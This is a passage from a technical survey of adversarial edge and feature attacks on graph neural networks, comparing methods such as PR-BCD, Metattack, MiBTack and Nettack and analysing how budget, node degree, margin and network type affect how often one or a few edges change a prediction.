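Their alternative, Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), works on a random sample of pairs, called a block. It gives each pair in the block a value, takes a gradient step and projects the values into the budget, as PGD does. The projection reduces many values to zero, and PR-BCD replaces those pairs with new random ones. If more than half of the pairs keep a nonzero value, it also replaces those with the lowest values, so that at least half of the block is new after each replacement. After a set number of steps it stops replacing pairs and only refines their values. It then samples whole edges, using the values as probabilities, and also tries the Δ pairs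 with the highest values. Its memory use depends on the size of the block, not on the square of the number of nodes.

A block covers very little of a large graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes an attack on OGB-arXiv that used a block of one million node pairs, ran for 200 steps, and then kept the best block fixed for 50 more. The graph has 14.3 billion pairs, so the attack considered at most 1.4% of them. This is enough when many edges do similar damage, because the attack needs to find only some of them. Geisler and colleagues found that, on small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as PGD over a wide range of block sizes. On larger graphs, small blocks did worse, but running the attack for longer made up some of the difference.

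A direct attack on one node depends much less on random sampling, because the only candidates are the pairs that include the target. OGB-arXiv has 169,342 such pairs for each target, so a block of one million could hold them all. Sampling matters again on the largest graph that Geisler and colleagues attacked, which has 111 million papers. To attack single papers there, they used PPRGo, a GNN that replaces layer-by-layer mixing with one weighted sum over each node's most important neighbours. The attack needed less than 11 gigabytes of memory.

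They also compared PR-BCD with SGA, which computes its attack on a linear surrogate and searches only a small subgraph. In evasion attacks on a GCN with a budget of half the target's degree, PR-BCD succeeded against 65% of targets in Cora-ML and SGA against 51%. Part of this gap could come from SGA's surrogate, since PR-BCD took its gradients from the GCN itself. But PR-BCD succeeded more often even against a linear network like SGA's surrogate, by 57% to 43%, so the restriction to a subgraph probably also makes SGA less effective.

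### Which nodes a shared budget goes to

When an attack aims to lower accuracy over a whole graph, all the nodes share one budget, and the loss function determines which edges are flipped. Geisler and colleagues noticed that cross-entropy, the usual loss, often rose during an attack while accuracy hardly changed. This happens because cross-entropy is steepest for nodes that are already badly misclassified. With two classes, the derivative of a node's cross-entropy with respect to the raw score of its correct class has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of that class, so it is largest when p is near zero.

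The table shows the size of this derivative for a node that is already badly misclassified, a node just on the correct side of the boundary, and a node that is confidently classified. A larger number means the attack gains more by working on that node.

| Loss | p = 0.02 | p = 0.52 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
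| Tanh margin | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

The Carlini–Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, is the margin cut off at zero. It ignores misclassified nodes but gives confident and borderline nodes equal weight, so an attack may use its whole budget on confident nodes without changing any labels. Geisler and colleagues propose the other two losses, masked cross-entropy and the tanh margin. Masked cross-entropy counts only the nodes that are still classified correctly. The tanh margin applies tanh, which is steep near zero and flattens away from it, to the margin between raw scores.

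Attacking nodes in order of their margin, smallest first, provably misclassifies as many nodes as possible under two assumptions. The nodes' neighbourhoods must not overlap, and the number of flips a node needs must depend only on its margin and grow with it. If an attack plan included a node with a large margin and left out one with a smaller margin, replacing the first with the second would take no more flips. The second assumption is crude, since degree matters as well, but it only needs to hold for the nodes that the attack reaches. In Cora-ML, each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins needed one flip.

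Masked cross-entropy worked well in greedy attacks but barely improved on cross-entropy in PGD. Geisler and colleagues trace this to the projection. Once a node is misclassified, its gradient under the masked loss is zero, so it no longer adds weight to the edge flips that caused the error. The projection subtracts μ from those weights at every step until they are too small and the network classifies the node correctly again. The attack then has to start over on that node. The tanh margin is still steep just past the decision boundary, so the attack keeps pushing the node farther from it, which makes the misclassification less likely to reverse.

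By changing 10% of Cora-ML's edges, a greedy attack reduced the GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 73.6% with cross-entropy and to 64.1% with masked cross-entropy. PGD reduced it to 72.0% with cross-entropy and 66.2% with the tanh margin. But when Geisler and colleagues tested the same altered graphs on some networks with built-in defences, cross-entropy did slightly more damage than the tanh margin.

None of this matters much when the attack has a single target, because the budget isn't divided among several nodes. Geisler and colleagues accept that cross-entropy is often sufficient for such attacks. With two classes, as explained earlier, it ranks the pairs of nodes in the same order as the raw margin.

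EvA, an attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, is a genetic algorithm that scores each altered graph by the network's accuracy instead of a substitute loss. They blame the weak results of the earlier genetic attack by Dai and colleagues on its loss function and on how it picked new flips. Scoring by accuracy was enough to beat the best gradient attacks, and better rules for picking new flips increased the lead. One end of each new flip must be an attacked node whose label has not yet changed, while the other can be any node. EvA caused an additional drop in accuracy of about 11% on average compared with the best earlier attack, so the relaxed attacks had stopped well short of the most damaging set of edges. Giving PR-BCD a larger block or more steps brought little improvement, while EvA kept improving with a larger population.

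### Raising and lowering the budget

A fixed budget of edge flips can be too small for the attack to succeed on some targets and larger than necessary for others. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, instead look for the fewest flips that change a given node's label, and define that number as the node's robustness. Their method, MiBTack, attacks a trained network, requires access to its weights, and changes only the target's own edges.

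MiBTack first estimates which wrong class is easiest to reach. It tries a one-edge attack towards each wrong class and starts its search from the edge that helped most. This guards against the mistake in the theory-paper example. Zhang and colleagues describe a Cora paper to which the GCN assigned a probability of 0.857 for the correct class, 0.055 for the runner-up and 0.036 for the next class. The 0.019 gap between the two wrong classes is a poor guide to which one takes fewer edges to reach.

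The search starts with a budget of one and repeats three steps:

1. Take a PGD step under the current budget, keeping only as many flips as the budget allows.
2. Turn every flip that still has a value into a whole flip, and run the network on the result.
3. If the label has changed, record the set if it is the smallest so far, and lower the budget. If not, raise the budget.

The budget falls after a success and rises after a failure, by one edge or about 10%, whichever is larger. A budget of 20 becomes 18 or 22, and a budget of 3 becomes 2 or 4. The search therefore crosses the decision boundary repeatedly, in shrinking steps, and stops after a set number of rounds or as soon as it finds a single edge that suffices.

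Joint search reduced the number of edge flips needed. For 250 Cora targets, MiBTack needed 330 flips in total, compared with 385 when Zhang and colleagues replaced its PGD step with a greedy one. Without the initial estimate of the nearest class, it needed 364. For poisoning attacks, the method pushes the target further past the decision boundary, which takes more edges but makes the wrong label more likely to survive retraining.

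The number of edges MiBTack uses is only an upper bound on the minimum, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as the minimum. If MiBTack changes a label with three edges but fails with two, there may still be two edges that would have worked. In their own test against a linear GCN on Pubmed, Nettack changed the labels of all the targets with 359 edges in total and MiBTack needed 364, so MiBTack missed a smaller set for at least one target. Nettack had an advantage here because its surrogate has the same form as that network.

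Exhaustive search can show whether a small set of edges is the smallest that works. If MiBTack finds a two-edge attack on a Cora paper, running the network on the 2,707 single flips shows whether one edge would have been enough. If it finds a three-edge attack, there are 3.66 million pairs to check, which takes about an hour at a thousand runs per second. For larger sets, a lower bound has to come from a proof. The method in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* takes one uncertain edge at a time, starting with those closest to the target, and splits the problem into a case where the edge keeps its original state and a case where it flips. If the number of edges in an attack equals the proven lower bound, that number is the true minimum.

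### Differentiating through training

The searches described so far hold the network's weights fixed, but in a poisoning attack each flip also changes the weights. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) includes this effect in the gradient. Its attack, generally known as Metattack, aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph.

The idea comes from methods that tune a training setting, such as the learning rate, by differentiating the final loss with respect to it. Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as such a setting. If training starts from weights θ₀ and takes T steps of gradient descent with learning rate α, each step is

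θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α ∇L(θₖ, A)

where L is the training loss. Every step uses A, so the final weights depend on A through the whole sequence. The gradient of the attacker's loss then has two parts:

∂Lₐₜₖ/∂A + ∂Lₐₜₖ/∂θ_T × dθ_T/dA

The first is the ordinary pairwise gradient, with the weights fixed. The second measures how changing an edge alters the trained weights, and computing it requires backpropagating through all the training steps, of which there were 100 in the experiments. The attack then greedily flips the pair with the largest gradient in favor of adding an absent edge or removing an existing one, provided that the flip isolates no node and barely changes the degree distribution. It retrains a linear surrogate from new random weights and repeats until the budget runs out.

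The attacker aims to raise the loss on the unlabelled nodes but does not know their labels. One version of the attack uses the loss on the labelled nodes instead. Another, which did better on average, first trains a model to predict the missing labels and treats the predictions as correct.

With changes to 5% of Cora-ML's edges, a GCN trained on the altered graph misclassified 24.5% of the unlabelled papers, compared with 16.6% on the original graph. An attack that used only the first part of the gradient reached 17.2%, so nearly all the damage came through the weights. In a second test, Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of the edges and tested the weights learned on each graph on both graphs. A GCN trained on the original graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. A GCN trained on the altered graph was only 52% accurate even on the original. Metattack works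 almost entirely by corrupting training, and it would do little harm to a lender that keeps using its January model. Xu and colleagues' comparison on a fixed GCN supports this, since Metattack raised the error on Cora to 22.7%, less than their greedy attack did.

Metattack's flips mostly follow the pattern expected from the arithmetic. About 71% added an edge between papers of different classes, and another 15% deleted an edge between papers of the same class. This pattern alone does not explain the damage, because a baseline that made such changes at random, with access to all the true labels, raised the error only to 18.0%.

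Metattack differentiates through training but chooses edges greedily, while PGD searches over edges jointly but keeps the network's weights fixed. Two later lines of work combine joint search with training. Xu and colleagues alternate PGD steps on the graph with steps that retrain the network. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes Meta-PGD, a version of PGD for poisoning, and applies the same principle to PR-BCD to handle larger graphs.

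### One edge per target and 5% of all edges

A budget of 5% of the edges allows 399 flips in Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges. All of these flips are in the graph at the same time, and one flip can affect many nodes. In an experiment with one edge per target, the researcher restores the original graph after each attack. Attacking all 2,529 unlabelled papers in Cora-ML this way would take flips equal to 32% of the edges, but no altered graph would contain more than one flip.

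The 5% budget therefore allows 399 flips instead of one, but spread evenly that is only one flip for every seven papers. Metattack increased the error by 7.9 percentage points, or about 200 papers, so it used about two flips for each additional mistake. A typical paper may need more or fewer, because the attack chose which papers to target and worked through the training of the whole network. A 5% limit also does not stop an attacker from concentrating dozens of flips on one node, unless each node has its own limit. Akhondzadeh and colleagues discuss one such rule, under which an attack may not raise any node's degree by more than a fixed fraction, such as half.

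The same percentage also allows different numbers of flips per node on different graphs. In Zügner and Günnemann's data, 5% of the edges is 188 flips for the 2,110 papers in Citeseer and 836 flips for the 1,222 political blogs, nearly eight times as many per node. When the budget is instead a share of the target's degree, 25% allows one flip for a node with four links and none for a node with three. Geisler and colleagues therefore tested each such budget only on nodes with enough links to receive at least one flip. This excludes the low-degree nodes, which a single edge can most easily push into another class.

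## How often one edge is enough, and what more edges add

On Cora, changing one well-chosen edge can flip the predicted label of between an eighth and two-thirds of the papers that an undefended GCN classifies correctly. The share is an eighth when the attacker may only delete a link close to the target, and two-thirds when the attacker knows the network's weights and may link the target to any other paper. In the largest benchmark of graph attacks, published in 2026, the figure is about a third, but most of the targets have an extreme degree or margin.

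### Deleting one nearby link

Dai and colleagues tested the most restricted attacker, which can only delete a single link within two steps of the target. They trained a GCN on each of three citation graphs and on a graph of one day's online trading. They then attacked 1,000 test papers in each citation graph and 812 test nodes in the trading graph, one at a time. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in percent. The last column gives the misclassification rate under exhaustive search, which is the share of correctly classified nodes that the network gets wrong after the attack. It equals the fall in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy.

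| Graph | No attack | Random deletion | GradArgmax | Exhaustive search | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 78.5 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 12.7 |
| Citeseer | 71.6 | 67.6 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 12.7 |
| Pubmed | 79.9 | 79.0 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 10.1 |
| Trading | 88.7 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 3.9 |

About one in eight correct predictions in Cora and Citeseer, and one in ten in Pubmed, depended on a single link. The result held on a second set of 500 papers per citation graph, where accuracy fell by 9 to 10 points. Nodes in the trading graph were harder to attack, possibly because they average about seven links each, compared with fewer than three in Citeseer.

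The gap of about a point between GradArgmax and exhaustive search is a larger share of the damage when less damage is possible. GradArgmax did 93% to 95% of the possible damage on the citation graphs but 68% on the trading graph.

Dai and colleagues also report that accuracy falls to 60% or lower when the attacker may change two edges. They did not pursue this, because most of these nodes have few links and removing two might change the correct label.

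### Choosing any edge

Adding edges does far more damage than deleting them. When Chen and colleagues tried every addition and deletion at each Cora target, additions could change more than five times as many labels as deletions, and one edge was enough for most papers. This is consistent with Dai and colleagues' 12.7% for deletions, since five times that is about 64%. The agreement is only rough because the two groups trained separate networks and had different rules about which links an attacker could delete.

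The results for MiBTack, which searches for the smallest set of edges that will change a label, lead to a similar figure. Zhang and colleagues reported that it needed 330 flips to change the labels of 250 Cora papers, an average of 1.32 each. Each paper took at least one flip, which leaves 80 extra flips, so at most 80 papers took more than one. At least 170 papers, or 68%, therefore needed only one edge. The true share could be higher, because MiBTack sometimes uses more edges than necessary.

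Geisler and colleagues found that 22.9% of nodes in Cora-ML needed only one flip. This is a lower bound, because these were the nodes with the smallest margins, and some nodes with larger margins presumably needed only one flip too.

### How the 2026 benchmark works

Ngo and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier studies tested attacks under different conditions. They point out, for instance, that the original tests of Nettack used only a GCN, that the FGA study never released its evaluation code, and that Geisler and colleagues did not compare PR-BCD with Nettack or FGA even on small graphs. Many studies also copied Nettack's method of picking 40 targets, which takes the ten nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 at random. This leaves out most of the highest-degree nodes because a graph has few of them.

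The benchmark covers seven attacks, six graphs and budgets of one to five edges. On the five smaller graphs, it works as follows:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Do this five times.
2. For each split, train the network under many different settings and keep the settings that do best on the validation nodes.
3. Train the network three times with those settings. Each time, pick 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly. These are the ten with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest degree, the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest margin, and ten at random.
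4. Attack each target separately, starting from the original graph.
5. Check the target's label with the trained weights, which gives the evasion result. Then retrain the network on the altered graph and check again, which gives the poisoning result.

Each success rate covers 750 attacks, from 15 runs of 50 targets each. The attacker has grey-box access, so every optimised attack relies on a surrogate model.

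Ngo and colleagues report more than 453,000 experiments, counting each training run as one. Of these, 354,501 were for choosing settings and 98,960 for evaluating attacks. For the GCN alone, step 2 tries 2,187 combinations of settings per split, including networks with two, three or four layers and networks that add or take the maximum of neighbours' messages instead of averaging them. Some of the "GCNs" in the results are therefore not the standard two-layer network, and in the deeper ones a target can receive features from nodes three or four steps away.

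### Results with one edge

The table gives the percentage of targets that an undefended GCN misclassified after an evasion attack with a budget of one edge. The "random edge" row is a control in which a random change replaces the attacker's choice.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge | 13 | 14 | 10 | – | – |
| L¹D-RND | 13 | 15 | 11 | 25 | 22 |
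| FGA | 28 | 25 | 36 | 62 | 62 |
| Nettack | 30 | 28 | 34 | 2 | 3 |
| PGD | 29 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 44 |
| PR-BCD | 32 | 35 | 30 | 70 | 58 |
| SGA | 26 | 23 | 34 | 52 | 45 |
| GOttack | 29 | 26 | 36 | 13 | 23 |

On the three citation graphs, the best attack succeeded against about a third of the targets. Random edges succeeded against 10% to 14%, because a fifth of the targets are the nodes with the smallest margins, where almost any disturbance may be enough. The best attack's success rate was about 2.5 times that of random edges on Cora and Citeseer, and about 3.5 times on Pubmed.

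The optimised attacks differ little on these graphs. On Cora, their rates range from 26% to 32%, and each attack's rate typically varied by four or five points from run to run. Their ranking also changes between citation graphs, with PR-BCD first on Cora and Citeseer but last among the optimised attacks on Pubmed. For a single edge on a graph like these, the choice of optimised attack matters less than whether the attacker optimises at all.

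### Why these are not rates for a whole graph

The 50 targets are not a representative sample of the graph. Cora has about 2,170 test papers in each split. The ten with the most links make up less than half a percent of these papers but a fifth of the targets, and the same is true of each of the other three extreme groups. Only the ten random targets resemble the papers that a user of the network would normally care about.

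Two of the extreme groups lower the measured success rate and two raise it, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. Suppose an attack succeeds against every low-margin target, half the low-degree targets, half the random ones, and none of the others. Its success rate on the benchmark would be 40%, while its rate on typical nodes would be 50%. If it failed against all the random targets and the other results stayed the same, its benchmark rate would be 30%, even though it almost never works on a typical node.

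The benchmark's figure for Cora is about half of what MiBTack's results imply, and selection may be one reason. Another may be that MiBTack uses the weights of the network under attack, while PR-BCD, the most successful attack on Cora in the benchmark, has to rely on a surrogate network. The two kinds of study also train their networks differently. The published results do not show how much each difference contributes.

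Ngo and colleagues say openly that they chose their targets to show different kinds of node, and the extreme groups are useful for that. But quoting the result as "one edge fools a GCN a third of the time" would be misleading, because the chosen targets are not a representative sample of nodes.

### From one edge to five

Larger budgets help most at the start. The table gives success rates in percent for evasion attacks on a GCN.

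| Graph and attack | 1 edge | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random edges | 13 | 20 | 24 | 29 | 30 |
| Cora, Nettack | 30 | 50 | 57 | 62 | 64 |
| Citeseer, Nettack | 28 | 45 | 50 | 59 | 60 |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 34 | 56 | 57 | 59 | 59 |
| OGB-arXiv, SGA | 37 | 49 | 56 | 57 | 59 |
| Squirrel, PR-BCD | 70 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 73 |

On Cora and Pubmed, the second edge raised the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. The third, fourth and fifth together added 14 points on Cora but only 3 on Pubmed. Success levelled off just below 60% on Pubmed and OGB-arXiv, as would happen if five edges were enough for nearly all the targets in three of the five groups and almost none in the other two. The plateau probably reflects the benchmark's mix of targets, so it isn't good evidence that 40% of a GCN's predictions on Pubmed are safe from five edges.

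The OGB-arXiv results rest on much less data. Ngo and colleagues used one split, so each figure combines 150 attacks instead of 750. They also capped computing time at 120 hours per experiment, and only SGA, PR-BCD and L¹D-RND finished in time. SGA had the highest success rate at every budget. PR-BCD's success rate rose from 23% with one edge to 39% with five, and L¹D-RND's rose from 16% to 37%, so with five edges an attack that uses no model nearly matched an optimised one.

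This is the opposite of what Geisler and colleagues found on Cora-ML, where PR-BCD beat SGA with a budget of half the target's degree. In their experiment, PR-BCD used the gradients of the network under attack, while in the benchmark it relied on a surrogate. The size of the graph may matter too, because PR-BCD samples its candidate edges at random.

### Budgets that grow with the target

Older studies report higher success rates because they allowed more changes. Nettack's near-total success on Cora in Zügner and colleagues' experiments is weak evidence of how often one edge is enough. Its budget was the target's degree plus two, which allows three changes for a paper with one link and 22 for a paper with 20.

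Chen, Wu and colleagues reported that direct FGA changed an average of 3.21 links per target on Cora. This average doesn't show how often one link was enough, and it counts each failed attack as 20 links. If one target in 20 had resisted, for example, the other 19 would have needed an average of only 2.3 links.

*Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) avoided the problem of choosing targets by attacking every node in Cora, with a budget of the node's degree plus three. Its classifier used node embeddings (lists of numbers that an algorithm learns for each node) instead of a GNN. On average, the attack caused 78% of nodes to be misclassified, compared with 34% for random flips. The simpler baseline attacks never succeeded against the best-connected nodes.

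### Well-connected nodes

Degree has the clearest effect in the benchmark. Ngo and colleagues grouped the targets by degree and averaged the misclassification rate over four undefended networks and three attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD) in the evasion setting. They do not state the budget for these averages, which probably include attacks that changed more than one edge.

| Degree | Cora | Citeseer |
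|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 4 | 65% | 60% |
| 6 | 58% | 51% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The rate for Cora rises again between degrees 10 and 12, where the standard deviations are around 40 points. Each of these groups probably contains few nodes, so one easy target can change the average a lot. Attacks that changed features instead of edges had an even larger gap between low-degree and high-degree nodes, with average success rates of 95% and 12%.

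In the benchmark's poisoning experiments on the three citation graphs, the attacks succeeded against only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets, although none of the networks had a defence. Zügner and colleagues found that Nettack succeeded against nearly all targets at every degree, but they allowed more changes for nodes with more links, while the benchmark never allowed more than five.

In the toy graph from earlier, the number of edges an attacker needs grows with the target's degree. Suppose the target t has several neighbours like a, each with a score of +1 and no other links, and the attacker can link t to nodes like u, each of which has a partner like w. Changing t's label takes one added edge if t has one neighbour, six if it has six, eight if it has nine, and 17 if it has 20. A budget of five fails against any such target with six or more neighbours, while a budget of the degree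 plus two always succeeds.

Both results are correct, but they apply to different attack budgets. Zügner and colleagues' table shows that a high degree does not protect a node from an attacker who can roughly double its number of links, while the benchmark shows that it does protect against an attacker who can change only a handful. The smaller budget is probably more realistic for a fraudster on a social network. An account with 200 contacts can add five more without anyone noticing, but adding 202 would take a lot of work and might well attract attention.

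The benchmark, which considers degree when choosing targets, also found success rates 9.8 points lower on average than an evaluation that ignored degree. The largest difference was on Pubmed, where PR-BCD's success rate against a GCN with a budget of three was 26 points lower. Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations which ignore degree overstate how fragile GNNs are. This is true for graphs where most nodes have many links, but less convincing for citation graphs like Cora, where the average paper has about four links and the ten best-connected papers are rare exceptions.

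### Small margins

Geisler and colleagues found that on Cora-ML, one edge flip was enough for all the nodes with the smallest margins, whatever their degree. This is the most direct evidence that the margin matters separately from the degree.

The random-edge control suggests the same for the benchmark. If random edges succeeded only against the low-margin group, their 13% success rate on Cora would mean they changed the labels of two-thirds of that group. They probably also succeeded against some low-degree targets, so the real share is likely lower. Either way, many of these successes reflect the network's existing uncertainty more than the attacker's skill.

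### Networks other than the GCN

Ngo and colleagues tested three other undefended networks. GraphSAGE processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. GIN is usually built to sum its neighbours' messages, and PNA combines several operations, such as the mean and the maximum. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of a one-edge Nettack evasion attack and of a random edge against each network on Cora.

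| Network | Nettack | Random edge |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30 | 13 |
| GIN | 27 | 18 |
| GraphSAGE | 22 | 16 |
| PNA | 29 | 29 |

GraphSAGE held up best on the small citation graphs. Nettack's evasion attacks succeeded against 45% of GraphSAGE's targets, averaged over three graphs and five budgets. But on OGB-arXiv, GraphSAGE was more vulnerable than the GCN. SGA succeeded against 41% of GraphSAGE's targets with one edge and 71% with five, compared with 37% and 59% for the GCN.

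PNA is a special case because it seems to be unstable under almost any change to a target's links, so the attacker gains little from choosing edges well. L¹D-RND, the rule that uses no model, was the most successful single-edge attack on PNA in Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, with success rates of 33%, 39% and 39%, but random edges reached 29%, 32% and 34%. On Pubmed, the results also varied by 26 points between runs, and L¹D-RND's rate fell to 18% when the budget rose to two edges. A larger budget should not make an attack weaker, so the one-edge figure is probably unreliable.

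PR-BCD's results show how much the choice of surrogate matters. In the benchmark it uses a GCN as its surrogate, and it was the best attack against GCNs on Cora and Citeseer. Against GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA, it did no better than FGA overall. Nettack was more consistent across networks, with the highest success rate in 36 of the 48 combinations of graph, network and budget above one edge.

The benchmark includes no graph transformers, which let nodes exchange information without being linked, and no classifiers that use a language model to process a node's text. A single edge might have much less influence on a network that relies mostly on text or can ignore the links. The benchmark's success rates for undefended models therefore apply to designs from 2016 to 2020 and may not hold for newer ones.

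### Retraining after the attack

Single edges did more damage in poisoning than in evasion, although poisoning is harder for an attacker to plan. Averaged over three citation graphs and four undefended networks, Nettack's success rate with one edge was 27.8% in evasion and 32.5% in poisoning. The increase came from the smaller graphs, with about 6 points on Cora and 9 on Citeseer. On Pubmed, the rate was 1 point lower in poisoning.

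None of the seven attacks accounts for retraining as Metattack does, so this gain did not come from doing so. Part of it may be chance, because two training runs can label nodes near the decision boundary differently, and the benchmark deliberately includes such nodes. A target that changes label only because of retraining still counts as a success for the poisoning attack.

The random-edge control gives a rough estimate of this effect. Against a GCN, the success rate of random edges rose by 2 points on both Cora and Citeseer after retraining, while Nettack's rose by 4 points on Cora and 8 on Citeseer. Retraining noise could therefore explain perhaps half of Nettack's increase on Cora and a quarter on Citeseer, if it affects both kinds of attack equally.

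On OGB-arXiv, however, SGA's average success rate against the GCN was the same whether the edges were changed before or after training, at every budget from one to five edges. The graph has about 1.2 million edges, so changing a handful around one target should hardly affect training. For a lender with millions of customers, a single-edge attack would probably work about equally well whether the false connection appeared before or after training.

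### Heterophilous graphs

One edge did the most damage on Squirrel and Chameleon, the two heterophilous graphs. PR-BCD succeeded against 70% of the GCN's targets on Squirrel with one edge, and four more edges added only 3 percentage points. Averaged over all seven attacks and the undefended networks, the success rate with one edge was 34% on the heterophilous graphs and 28% on the homophilous ones. With five edges, it was 47% on the heterophilous graphs and 52% on the homophilous ones.

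The high rates on Squirrel are surprising because the benchmark lists about 42 edges per node, compared with about two in Cora. By the reasoning for citation graphs, a single edge should matter very little there. The likely explanation is that a GCN does poorly on graphs where linked nodes are unlike, so many of its correct predictions may have small margins. Results for GraphSAGE fit this explanation. The best single-edge evasion attack succeeded against 36% of its targets on Squirrel and 29% on Chameleon, about half the rate for the GCN. GraphSAGE keeps the target's own features separate from its neighbours', so it can rely more on the target's features when the neighbours are uninformative.

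The choice of attack also matters much more here than on citation graphs. With one edge, success rates against the GCN on Squirrel range from 2% for Nettack to 70% for PR-BCD. Nettack still reached only 2% with five edges, so a test using Nettack alone would wrongly suggest that the network is almost immune to edge changes.

L¹D-RND's rate on Squirrel rose from 25% with one edge to 65% with two. The one-edge rate had a standard deviation of 33 points across runs. L¹D-RND decides at random whether to add or delete an edge, so its one-edge results should be given little weight.

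### Tuning the network

Many earlier studies attacked networks with fixed settings, but a company would normally tune its network before using it. Ngo and colleagues compared attacks on fixed and tuned networks. Across all the undefended networks, citation graphs, attacks and budgets, tuning changed the success rate by 5.2 points on average. The largest changes were a fall of 16 points and a rise of 19.

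Tuned networks were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, and sometimes harder on Pubmed. The largest differences were for GIN and GraphSAGE. Tuning had much less effect on single-edge evasion attacks against a GCN. It changed no attack's success rate by more than 4 percentage points, which is within the usual variation between runs.

The benchmark did not tune the random starting values for training. Ngo and colleagues note that these can also affect a network's robustness, and that testing them would have required hundreds of thousands more training runs.

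## Changing a prediction without touching the target's own edges

An attacker who cannot edit the target's links can still affect its prediction by editing its neighbours' links. This does less harm than editing the target's links, and it rarely works against targets with many neighbours. The attacker can also change another node's features or add a new node with invented features. A single new node can do more harm than any link between two existing nodes.

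### How influence travels through a neighbour

If the attacker links a to u in the four-node graph and leaves t's only link, to a, in place, u's features reach t through a in the second layer. The features of w do not reach t, because w is three steps away. The target's score falls from 0.5 to 0.204, so the network still labels it correctly, whereas the direct link t–u lowered the score to −0.018.

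Of the 0.296 lost, 0.136 comes from u's features. The other 0.160 comes from the rise in a's degree, which reduces a's weight on t.

The same flip affects the neighbour a more than the target, lowering a's score from 0.5 to 0.031. If the fraudster takes over a friend's account and links it to reliable customers, the lender's model may change the friend's label before the fraudster's.

Indirect edges, like direct ones, do less damage when the target has more neighbours. In the table, the target t has one or more neighbours like a, and the attacker links u either to t or to one of those neighbours.

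| Neighbours of t | Score before | Drop from linking t to u | Drop from linking a neighbour to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.296 |
| 4 | 0.885 | 0.330 | 0.170 |
| 9 | 1.207 | 0.219 | 0.116 |

The indirect edge does a little over half the damage of the direct one in every row. An attack through one neighbour is also limited because the target's degree does not change, so its other neighbours keep their full weight. If the target has four neighbours, the three untouched ones contribute 0.664. Nodes like u attached to the fourth can subtract at most 0.258, however many there are, so the label cannot change. Adding one indirect edge through each of the four neighbours lowers the score to 0.207, which is still not enough to change the label, although four direct edges would change it.

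### Indirect edge attacks in experiments

Zügner and colleagues tested an influencer version of Nettack that works through five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. The budget was again the target's degree plus two, and the attack could change edges or the neighbours' features. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN still classified correctly after retraining. The random attack links the target itself to randomly chosen nodes of other classes.

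| Graph | No attack | Influencer Nettack | Random direct links | Direct Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90 | 67 | 61 | 1 |
| Citeseer | 88 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| Political blogs | 93 | 86 | 36 | 6 |

Random links at the target did more harm than optimised changes elsewhere. The direct attack still did significant damage with knowledge of only a tenth of the graph, but the influencer attack needed about three-quarters.

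Even these results may not come entirely from indirect edges, because the rules for an influencer attack allow a neighbour to delete its own link to the target.

Chen, Wu and colleagues set a stricter rule for indirect FGA by letting it change only links that do not touch the target, but they allowed up to 20 changes. They attacked 20 random nodes from each class, then the 40 nodes with the most links in each graph. The table gives success rates against a GCN in percent.

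| Graph | Direct, random targets | Indirect, random targets | Direct, best-connected targets | Indirect, best-connected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100 | 88 | 87 | 55 |
| Citeseer | 100 | 91 | 100 | 66 |
| Political blogs | 86 | 26 | 45 | 5 |

The blogs average about 26 links each, so 20 changes elsewhere in the graph usually cannot outweigh a target's own neighbours. On Cora, the indirect attack needed 6.8 changes on average for the random targets, and the direct attack needed 3.2. The 6.8 average again counts each failure as 20 changes, so the indirect attacks that succeeded took about five.

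Indirect FGA succeeded against 88% of Cora targets, while influencer Nettack changed the outcome for only about a quarter of the targets that the GCN had classified correctly. For a paper with four links, Nettack could make six changes and FGA 20, which probably explains much of the gap. FGA could also use any link that did not touch the target, while Nettack had to attack through five neighbours. Both budgets are far above one edge, so neither result shows how often a single indirect edge is enough.

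### Attacking through one other node

*Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who controls one account other than the target's. In the first version, the attacker changes only that account's features. In the second, the attacker adds or deletes one edge, chosen using the pairwise gradient. The network's weights stay fixed in both.

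They compared the two versions on three citation graphs and on a graph of Twitter users, where the task is to identify hateful accounts. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent.

| What the attacker changes | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Features of a random node two steps away | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Features of a random node within two steps | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
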